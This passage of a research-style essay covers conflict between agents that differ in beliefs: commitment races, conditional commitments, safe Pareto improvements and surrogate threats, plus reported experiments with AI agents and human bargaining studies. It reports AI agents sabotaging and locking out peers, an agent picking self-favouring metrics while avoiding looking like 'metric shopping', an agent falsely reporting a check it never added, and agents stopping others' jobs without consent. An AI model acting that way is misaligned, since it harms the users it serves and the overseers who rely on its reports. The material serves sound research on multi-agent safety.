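Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B has committed. By committing, A gains 40 if B has not committed and loses 5 if B has. A should therefore commit if 40(1 − q) > 5q, which holds when q is below 8/9, or about 89 per cent. B gains 30 by committing if A has not committed and loses 15 if A has, so B should commit unless it thinks A is more than 67 per cent likely to have committed. If each thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to commit, both commit and they fight.

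A and B can still fight even if each accurately predicts how likely the other is to commit. In one equilibrium, A commits two-thirds of the time and B commits eight-ninths of the time, and neither can do better by changing its odds. Both commit, and therefore fight, in about 59 per cent of cases. In two other equilibria, only one agent commits and they don't fight, but A and B disagree about which of them should commit.

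In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could be drawn into a race to commit first. He calls agents that choose only by expected consequences both "bullies" and "cowards", because they threaten others when they expect it to work and give in to credible threats. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

An agent can commit "first" without acting earlier in time, because what matters is what each agent knows about the other when it chooses. If B knows that A will check for commitments before deciding, B should commit, because A will see the commitment and yield. A would be better off if B thought A could not check. Agents as a group would benefit from learning more about each other before they commit, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

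The agents in Kokotajlo's post want different things, and the post is an argument without a formal model or experiment. The launch example shows that a difference in probabilities can create the same incentive.

### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to see the danger and choose better commitments, because the pressure to be early may make them commit before they are wise enough. Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but this does not reassure him, because people cannot bind themselves for life on a whim, while an AI might only have to change its code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks readers to imagine that she could have bound herself to do it. Some AIs might also be harder to retaliate against than people,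 or care less about their reputations.

Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would also fall for many other bad arguments for acting immediately, and would therefore be too incompetent to do much damage. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but would not rely on it. He says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could escape the race by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is that the proposal could keep a small clash between the two sides' commitments from becoming a disaster. If A and B refused to simulate each other before committing, neither would gain an advantage by committing first, but both could still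 commit without knowing what the other had done.

Another idea is to impose a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, so that A and B could see that their demands clash and withdraw them. But each would then want to confirm its own demand while the other withdraws, so the race could start again at the end of the waiting period.

### Promises that depend on the other side's promises

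An agent can instead commit to cooperating only if the other does. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) showed how, using programs that can read each other. In the original launch example, where a fight lowers each agent's payoff by 20, A and B could both submit a program that accepts the coin toss if the other program is an exact copy, and otherwise insists on its own plan. If both do, they toss the coin. If A submits anything else, B's program will insist, and the best A can get is 20 from fighting instead of 40 from the toss. Likewise, if B submits anything else, the best it can get is −50 instead of −30.

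An unconditional promise would not achieve this, because if A bound itself to offer the toss whatever B did, B would insist and get its way. But Tennenholtz's method requires exact copies, so two programs written to do the same thing would fight if one contained an extra comma. A program that predicts the other's behaviour can avoid this problem, as the programs for conditional disclosure do.

Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a much more general result in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). As Clifton summarises it, agents that can make conditional commitments and use a shared lottery can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. In the original launch example, these outcomes include any lottery that both agents prefer to fighting. The theorem does not specify which one A and B should choose, so their programs may still contain incompatible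 demands.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) avoids such clashes by making every commitment depend on everyone's consent. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them commit, the system enforces the plan. If any agent refuses, they all act freely. The agents do not have to reveal their code or their plans for other situations.

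Under these rules, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Zhu and colleagues also trained self-interested agents on several such games, and agents using their method earned higher rewards than those using independent learning, contracts that transfer rewards, or a mediator. In all of these games the agents had different goals, so the results apply only indirectly to disputes about facts. The method also needs an environment that enforces the plan, and it would not end a commitment race if A and B could still make unilateral commitments elsewhere.

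### Different ideas of a fair compromise

In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are rules for dividing the gains from avoiding a fight. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. A simpler rule gives both sides equal gains. A and B want only what is best overall, so they don't care about fairness for its own sake, but they still need some rule for deciding how far each view should prevail. If a fight reduces the value of the outcome by 45,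 the rules lead to different lotteries.

| Rule | Chance of launching | Worth by A's estimate | Worth by B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 50% | 40 | −30 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 54% | 43 | −32 |
| Nash | 59% | 48 | −36 |

Fighting is worth −5 and −75 to the two agents, so both much prefer any of these lotteries to a fight. But if A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they fight even though the two solutions differ by only about five percentage points.

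Agents that use the same rule for fairness can still disagree about what is fair if their beliefs differ, although *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) lists different notions of fairness and incompatible beliefs as separate challenges for cooperation. Suppose A and B both accept the Nash solution, but A thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight and B thinks A's chance is 40 per cent. A calculates that the fair chance of launching is 69 per cent and B calculates 49 per cent, so each may see the other's honest demand as bullying.

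Clifton points to a rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised for agents with different standards of fairness. An agent should respond to an unfair demand so that the other side expects to get slightly less than it would from a fair one. Suppose B considers 54 per cent a fair share for A, and A demands 59. B could accept 91 per cent of the time and fight the other 9 per cent. If A gets nothing from a fight, it can expect just under 54 per cent on average, slightly less than if it had asked for 54. If A demands 59 per cent anyway because it sincerely considers that fair, they will probably still avoid a fight.

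The rule influences A's demand only if A learns of it before committing to a demand. A might, for example, expect B to give in and so commit early to demanding the launch outright. B must also be able to bind itself to fighting in the 9 per cent of cases, even though accepting would be better for both.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) proposes "norm-adaptive" policies, which let an agent follow different rules of fairness with different partners. If A prefers the Nash solution but will also accept Kalai–Smorodinsky, and B will accept only the latter, they settle on 54 per cent. In the paper's experiments, such policies made learning agents cooperate significantly more often. But a flexible agent is easier to exploit. If B knows that A will also accept equal gains, B has a reason to insist on them, which would move the launch down to 50 per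 cent.

Clifton also suggests that agents adopt backup procedures. If their demands clash, they bargain about how to resolve the clash, and if those proposals clash too, they bargain again. The extra rounds give them more chances to make compatible proposals, though an agent that expects another round may be less willing to give way in the current one.

### Making a clash less destructive

Agents that may fail to agree on what is fair can still try to make the failure less harmful. This is the idea behind safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalised in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes them as changes to how agents bargain that make all parties better off, whatever their original strategies.

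Suppose A and B agree that if both of them commit to getting their way, they will simulate the fight and the loser will comply. The simulation has the same even odds as a real fight but destroys nothing. A clash is now worth 40 to A instead of −5, and −30 to B instead of −75. If there is no clash, the agreement changes nothing. The agents do not have to share a standard of fairness. Neither loses bargaining power as long as they make the same demands as before.

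That condition is hard to guarantee. Suppose A was almost certain that B would commit, and so had decided to hold back. Without the agreement, B would have cancelled the launch, which is worth 0 to B. Under the agreement, A no longer fears a clash and commits as well, and the resulting lottery is worth −30 to B. B should therefore refuse the agreement unless it is confident that A will not become more willing to commit. DiGiovanni treats the general version of this problem as unsolved, including how to state precisely what the parties must be able to rely on.

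*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. The agents' programs bargain as they otherwise would and look for a better outcome only if bargaining ends in conflict. The improvement DiGiovanni and colleagues study leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. DiGiovanni's research agenda aims to relax the result's assumptions, some of which concern the agents' beliefs about each other.

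A related proposal aims to make threats less damaging. Clifton's example is an AI that treats a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it treats a threat against what its overseers care about. Someone seeking a concession could then threaten to simulate clouds, and would do no damage if the threat failed. The AI must give in to the harmless threats just as often as it would have given in to real ones, or nobody will bother to make them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the proposal to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017.

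It can also be hard to tell whether any safe improvement is available. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements based on promises that others can verify only after the fact. It gives efficient methods for some versions of the problem and proves that others are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers might rule these improvements out by mistake. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not change its values so that threats would target something harmless. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes planned tests of whether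 AI models already behave or reason in ways that would rule out such improvements.

### When better commitments make things worse

Most of these remedies rely on agents' ability to make credible commitments, which can also do harm. Clifton warns that if commitments became somewhat more credible, agents might threaten each other more often, and total losses from conflict could rise.

The launch example shows how better commitment technology can leave both agents worse off. Suppose a fight lowers each agent's payoff by 45, and an attempt to commit succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, with any failure visible to everyone. A and B decide at the same moment whether to try, and both do, because each thinks the other will probably fail. They fight only when both commitments succeed, which happens 4 per cent of the time, and the situation is worth 38 to A and −32 to B. If better technology raises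 the success rate to 60 per cent, both still try, but they fight 36 per cent of the time, and the situation is worth only 24 to A and −46 to B. Both would have been better off if neither had been able to commit, because they would have tossed a coin instead.

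## Experiments with AI agents

Unlike the agents in these models, real AI agents make calculation errors, and researchers have only recently begun to record what happens when several of them interfere with each other. On 13 August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in the company's AI models, published an experiment that closely resembles the fight over the reservoir.

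### Three agents and one program

The team started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told them all to rewrite the same Python program, the backend of an online service, which was on a fourth machine. Each copy had to use a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and at first none had any information about the others. The team ran the test 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. It designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

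With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They guarded their own work, sabotaged the others', and used more aggressive methods as the runs went on.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent took away the others' access. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent refused to continue. In a truce, all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. Some runs never settled.

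Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. Sonnet 5 came second, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or did not end, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98 per cent figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and joined a truce. Such a late truce works when the only damage is to accounts and files that someone can restore, but it would be worth much less after an irreversible act.

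Anthropic suspects that two things decide whether agents settle a conflict. The first is whether a model keeps considering what the others are thinking and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating in the name of their instructions. The second is whether a model judges well when to stop. Developers want an agent to get past obstacles without help but to turn to a human when its instructions are unclear. Both factors remain suspicions because the team did not vary either one separately. The team also warns that a more capable model is not always more cooperative and can use force sooner.

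### How the agents came to see each other as enemies

When an agent finds its work undone, that alone is weak evidence of an enemy. Suppose the agent thinks a colleague with different orders is ten times as likely as a saboteur to be sharing the machine. Either would have replaced its program, so the discovery leaves the odds at ten to one, and the chance of a saboteur is about 9 per cent. In the earlier example of good and hostile agents, a good agent struck first only if the chance that the other agent was hostile was above 11 per cent.

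Suppose the agent overreacts and locks the other out. The other agent thinks a saboteur is twice as likely as a colleague to do this. Its odds that the first agent is a colleague fall from ten to one to five to one, which makes the chance of a saboteur 17 per cent, and it strikes back. The first agent's mistaken suspicion led it to act in a way that gave the other real grounds for suspicion.

All three agents had the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, but they still formed false beliefs about each other's motives. Each could in principle have concluded that the others meant no harm by asking what it would have done in their place, but only if it knew that they were copies of itself. At least one, an instance of Mythos Preview, apparently did not know this. It considered ending the fight by cutting off the others' access, but worried that this might harm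 "real colleagues".

Two copies of one model would have an advantage in Schelling's department store problem, where two separated people must guess where to meet, because the copies would probably think of the same floor. But thinking alike can cause collisions when copies need to choose differently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game together gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a third, agents that shared a limited job queue and could not coordinate all tried to get through by sending requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

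The three agents fought over the backend partly because their instructions conflicted. Even if they had known everything about each other, at least two would have had to give up the language they had been told to use. But they were also wrong about each other's motives, and the truces suggest that this mistake caused much of the fighting. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised in notes to each other, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in, even though their orders were still incompatible. Anthropic does not report a version in which the agents knew about each other from the start, which would have shown how much of the fighting came from the false belief.

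How closely this case resembles a conflict between agents with shared values depends on whom the agents were working for. If all three orders came from one company, it presumably wanted a single working backend, and three intent-aligned agents would have disagreed only about which language it preferred. The agents that asked for a human treated the conflict as this kind of disagreement.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest to compare how well the program performed in each language, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded to the Rust agent. A test would settle the launch in the same way, except that here the agents first had to agree on what to measure. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Che and Kartik's adviser has a similar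 motive when he hides unfavourable evidence without forging any. The losing agents kept their word although nothing forced them to, whereas the loser of the coin toss would not have kept his. By conceding, they abandoned what their users had asked for.

### Agents that differ only in what they know

In another test in Anthropic's study, agents had the same model and the same task, and differed only in their evidence. Groups of four chose between two options, for example when hiring someone or buying a property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Individual agents also had facts of their own, which together should have shown that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

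Anthropic ran this test 400 times with each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case, so the problems themselves were not hard.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's agents almost always reach the best answer by exchanging only probabilities. Anthropic's agents could have told each other what they knew. The study compares Anthropic's agents to groups of people, who often keep what they know to themselves or stop arguing for it once a consensus has formed.

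Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a disagreement about facts alone, and the agents failed by agreeing too easily. But they also had no way to fight, since they could talk and vote but could not carry out their own choices or block each other's.

The study separately tested whether agents can tell whom to believe. A single agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, without being able to see the relevant conditions. It relied on four scripted informants that each described part of the situation, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict what the honest informants said. Nobody warned the agent that an informant might be unreliable.

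As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Newer models generally scored closer to an ideal listener that ignores the liar as soon as contradictions expose it. The LessWrong summary *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* points out that in practice there may be more liars, and they may support each other's stories. It suggests repeating the test with 30 to 50 informants, some of them colluding.

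AI agents can trust too much, as when one believes a liar, or too little, as when a group ignores the one member who has the decisive fact. Anthropic therefore expects that making a model generally more sceptical would fix the first problem but worsen the second. People rely on institutions as well as their own judgement to decide whom to believe. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from interested parties but protect lone witnesses. AI agents have no equivalent yet.

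Teams of agents can also give too little weight to their best-informed member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, by Pappu, El and colleagues, studied teams that organise themselves without fixed roles. According to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), the teams did worse than their most capable member, even when they knew which one it was, because they tended to average the expert's opinion with the others'. The problem grew with the size of the team. Suppose A is an expert on the launch and B is not. A puts the chance of success at 90 per cent and B at 20, so the average is 55 and they launch. If another novice joins and also says 20, the average falls to 43 and they cancel, although nobody has learned anything new about the launch.

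Agents may ignore or exclude a dissenter rather than average its view with their own. In other research from Anthropic, teams with a common goal found solutions that were more effective than a single agent's but less ethical. Infobae reports that agents that gave no thought to ethics ignored messages from agents that did, or left those agents out of later conversations. It also describes agents with ethical doubts going along with a group in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

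destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* describes research from NTT Research and Harvard University in which adding agents beyond a certain number could, depending on the task, split a group into camps that interpreted the same evidence differently. These camps resemble A and B when they still disagree after sharing all their evidence, but the article reports poorer decisions and no fighting.

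### Coding in pairs

Agents can also fail together when none of them is hostile and their tasks are compatible. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same open-source program. The researchers knew that a solution existed because they had written a version of each program with all the features. However, their own separate solutions for the two features clashed in 77 per cent of the tasks.

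Each agent saw only its own assignment and worked on its own copy of the code. It could send messages to its partner but not see its partner's work. The researchers then merged the two copies and tested both features. If the copies were incompatible, both agents failed, so neither could gain by obstructing the other.

Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25 per cent of the tasks, about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

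The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced overlapping edits. Yet pairs that could talk succeeded no more often than pairs that could not. The agents mostly discussed who would change which lines and neglected what the changes should do. One pair divided up the lines successfully but failed because the agents never discussed which values their code should use. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the edits clashed in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent otherwise.

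Khatua and colleagues read through 50 of the failures to find their causes.

| Cause | Share of failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it were not |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | Agents did not pass on what mattered or did not answer questions |

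These shares are rough because there were only 50 cases, but the two largest causes are not the ones the theory would suggest. Many of these agents received a clear message and then planned as though they had not, whereas Aumann's agents take account of everything they hear. The broken promises also differ from the launch example, where the loser of the coin toss has a reason to break its word. One agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing, and the agent had nothing to gain from this. A binding agreement would have helped only if it also required someone to verify the work.

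Khatua and colleagues suspect that training partly causes the failures of expectation. Models learn to distrust claims they can't check, because users may try to mislead them, but an agent that can't see its partner's code has to rely on what its partner says. This explanation doesn't fit well with the lying-informant test, in which models believed false reports that they could have detected. The agents may instead have lost track of what their partners told them.

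In rare cases, pairs of agents coordinated well without prompting. Some split the work and both confirmed the split, or assigned each other exact ranges of lines. In others, one agent offered a choice between complete plans and the other picked one.

Newer models collide less, but often because they avoid each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, swarms of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. In the largest swarms, agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but the typical agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

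### One agent for each user

People increasingly use their own agents to manage things they share with others, such as a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents that each serve one user with a single coordinator agent that serves all the users. The Anthropic Fellows Program supported the study, which covers 77 scenarios and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

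The scenarios are set in four environments. In the first, researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four agents want to get changes into a shared program before a deadline. In the third, patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, so someone with a routine appointment has to reschedule. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange group meals and trips. The table gives the two Claude models' scores in the first three environments, as percentages of the best possible result, for teams that could exchange messages.

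| Environment | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Shared program | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the fourth environment, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

These agents did not share values, since each served a different user. The coordinator could see everyone's requests and also had no reason to favour one user over another. The gap between team and coordinator therefore does not show whether the teams did worse mainly because information was split among the agents or because the agents served different users.

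The clinic experiment partly separates the two. In half of its scenarios, a patient's agent learned all the facts about the emergency in one call, and in the other half it learned them over two to five calls. The agents' loyalties were the same in both. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the team was 36 percentage points behind the coordinator when the facts were scattered and 4 points behind when they came together. With Opus 5, the gap hardly changed, at 14 and 12 points. In 80 per cent of the scattered cases that Opus 5's team missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still did not get an appointment in time. Often the agents had booked a later day to avoid displacing anyone, which looks more like poor judgement about what to do than a lack of information.

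In the first environment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually finished more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it, though the interference may not have been the reason. A fight over the launch is pure waste, but an agent that stops a less important job may be doing what a good coordinator would have done.

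A different problem was that many agents did nothing. As the groups grew from four members to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

When the groups ordered food or booked trips, an agent could place the order before reading its messages. The special request reached the ordering agent in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but the agent had it in view when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 per cent. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, agents also made claims about people that their information did not support. Game theorists usually explain false statements by a motive to mislead, which lets a listener guess which way a statement is biased. The listener can't do this if an agent makes things up without a motive.

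### The remedies that helped

Each environment needed its own remedy. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader, an agent with no jobs of its own that told the others what to put first. Teams of every size did better with a leader. When the researchers instructed the leader to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight even beat the coordinator. Adding a leader is a version of the advice to let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues give to agents who might otherwise act alone.

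On the shared program, telling the agents which changes mattered most and which one to leave out was enough for teams with a leader to reach 97 per cent of the best result, although the researchers ran only five trials of each scenario. Opus 5 teams that knew the priorities did about as well without a leader.

At the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent and the Sonnet 5 team's from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent. The instructions required the agents to give every urgent patient a same-day appointment, act on information that came through another caller, and complete the booking before ending the call. Both teams then did better than their coordinators, which had worked without these instructions.

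Letting only one agent, the leader, place the group order worked no better than rerunning the failed cases. Paliskara and colleagues got better results by blocking every order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73 per cent of the cases it had previously failed, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without the block. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62 and 30 per cent.

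A leader also made little difference in Anthropic's game-building experiment, where one version put a "CEO" agent in charge. A leader seems to help when nobody is setting priorities, but not much when agents act on old information or don't know what a good result looks like. None of these remedies was tested on an agent that firmly believed the leader was about to cause a disaster.

Paliskara and colleagues plan to release three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Other researchers could use it to compare models and remedies, but many could not afford to. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

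### How far the results carry

None of these experiments gives agents the same goal, varies only their beliefs, and lets them obstruct each other. The fact-pooling test meets the first two conditions, and the fight over the backend meets the third. Researchers could combine the two fairly easily by telling three copies of a model to move a program to whichever language would serve the company best, showing each copy different test results, and letting each overwrite the others' work. By varying how strongly the results conflicted and how much was at stake, they could check whether agents fight where the launch example predicts they will. A further version could give the same results to three different models, so that only their priors would differ.

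All the experiments used artificial settings, some of which the researchers designed to cause conflict. The results can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. The 120 runs with each model show fairly precisely how it behaves in that one situation, but reveal little about how it would behave in others. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more than its copies did, because they will have different backgrounds and come from different developers.

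Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic or researchers it supports, and concerns Anthropic's own models. The company has published results that reflect badly on its models, but outsiders did not choose the tests. In *Worse Together*, Claude models also judged whether an agent had consent and whether it had made something up, and nobody compared these judgements with human ones. The main scores don't depend on these judgements, since the researchers calculated the scores directly from the record of each run.

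CooperBench, by researchers at Stanford University and the software company SAP, is one outside check. Another is *AgentWorld*, by Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at universities. In it, teams of 3 to 20 agents pursued a common goal in an online role-playing game. The best of the four models tested succeeded in 52 per cent of the tasks. Teams failed because communication broke down, agents confused their roles, or agents could not keep to a shared plan. These results support the finding that agents with a common aim often coordinate badly, but they don't show whether such agents would attack each other.

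The results also become outdated quickly. CooperBench's leading models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than any that Anthropic tested in the fight over the backend, where Opus 4.6 rarely made peace and Mythos 5 nearly always did. In the research on ethics in teams, the gap between a team and a single agent was much smaller with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1, according to Infobae. But the improvement is uneven, and teams of Opus 5, which is newer than any of these Opus models, still completed less than half as much valuable work on the computing budget as a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone.

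## Experiments with people who had a common goal or the same evidence

Groups of people, like most of Anthropic's groups of agents, fail to pool what their members know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked 228 students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. The students read about the candidates, discussed them in groups of four and then agreed on a choice.

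Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In 18 groups every member read all of these points, and 83 per cent of those groups chose A. In the other groups each member read only some of them. The table gives the numbers for one version.

| | A's good points | A's bad points | B's good points | B's bad points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
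| What each member read | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| What the four members had between them | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each member had read two different good points about A, so the group could have put together the full list. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no single member can see which option is best. Of the 38 groups with divided information that reached a decision, only seven chose A. In the version in the table, 61 per cent of members preferred B before the discussion and 75 per cent did after it.

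Stasser and Titus offer two reasons. First, a fact known to all four members has four chances of coming up. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that everyone knows comes up 76 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one person knows. Second, people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, because they remember those facts better and others expect them to argue for their choice.

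In a second version, half of each group read material that favoured B and the other half read material that favoured C. Stasser and Titus had expected this disagreement to make the groups exchange more facts. But only 12 per cent of these groups chose A, compared with 24 per cent in the first version, a difference that could be due to chance. All seven groups that chose A included at least two people who had preferred A from the start, so discussion alone may never have persuaded a group to choose A.

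Everyone had known that the others might have information they lacked. Stasser and Titus tested what people remembered before and after the discussions, which they did not record. Members came away remembering more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, and hardly any more of its bad points. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, looked at what groups of three discussed when they had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that a single member knew. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of dozens of hidden-profile studies and found the same general pattern.

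The students had a common task and no evident reason to mislead each other, so these experiments show that people can fail to share evidence even without a conflict of interest. They don't show whether such people would fight over a disagreement, because little depended on the choice, no student could impose a candidate on the others, and none thought that the wrong candidate would be a disaster.

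### Reading the same file from opposite sides

People can also disagree when they have the same facts. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. According to Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), both people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case, and each knew that the other had read them too. Each then predicted how much a judge had awarded based on the same file, and received a small bonus if the prediction was within $5,000.

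The two sides had half an hour to settle. Every five minutes both made an offer, and if the offers did not overlap, each lost $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. If the sixth round also failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The sums were imaginary, but every $10,000 was worth a dollar in cash.

In a series of experiments like this one, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as high as defendants did, and pairs with very different predictions were much more likely to end up in court. A stubborn person might both predict a favourable award and refuse to compromise, so this does not prove that the predictions caused the failures to settle. The 1995 experiment therefore varied when people learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the file, while others found out only after they had read it and made their prediction. Those who knew their side first settled less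 often.

The conflict of interest was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the difference. People who knew their role apparently read the file in their own side's favour, and that made agreement harder.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried to remove the bias. They used the same lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards a course grade. Everyone knew their role from the start, but about half the pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

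| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average excess of the plaintiff's prediction over the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Ten pairs never settled. Their predictions were $41,800 apart on average, compared with $6,562 for the pairs that did.

The theory of optimistic bargaining helps explain why a gap of $41,800 between the two sides' predictions matters so much. A pair that never settled lost $50,000 in fees between them, so before the first round, some settlement looked better to both sides than waiting for the judge if their predictions were less than $50,000 apart. Each failed round cost the pair $10,000 of those fees. After one failure, settling could save a pair only $40,000, so if their predictions were $41,800 apart, no settlement looked better to both sides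 than the judge's award.

The size of the effect of knowing one's role is less clear. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis that included the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful. They also found that the effect came entirely from how people weighed the legal arguments. The size of the effect of listing weaknesses is also uncertain, because the result is based on nine failures in one group and one in the other.

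*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other districts were a fair comparison for setting pay. Each side's answers were biased towards its own interests, and the bias was related to failures to agree. But negotiators who name a well-paid district may be bargaining rather than saying what they believe, and this is harder to rule out in a survey than in an experiment where participants are paid for accurate predictions.

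These experiments show how people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence and lose money as a result. The participants did not share a goal, because every dollar the plaintiff won came from the defendant. They may have read the file in their own favour because they had something to gain.

### Advocates with nothing to gain

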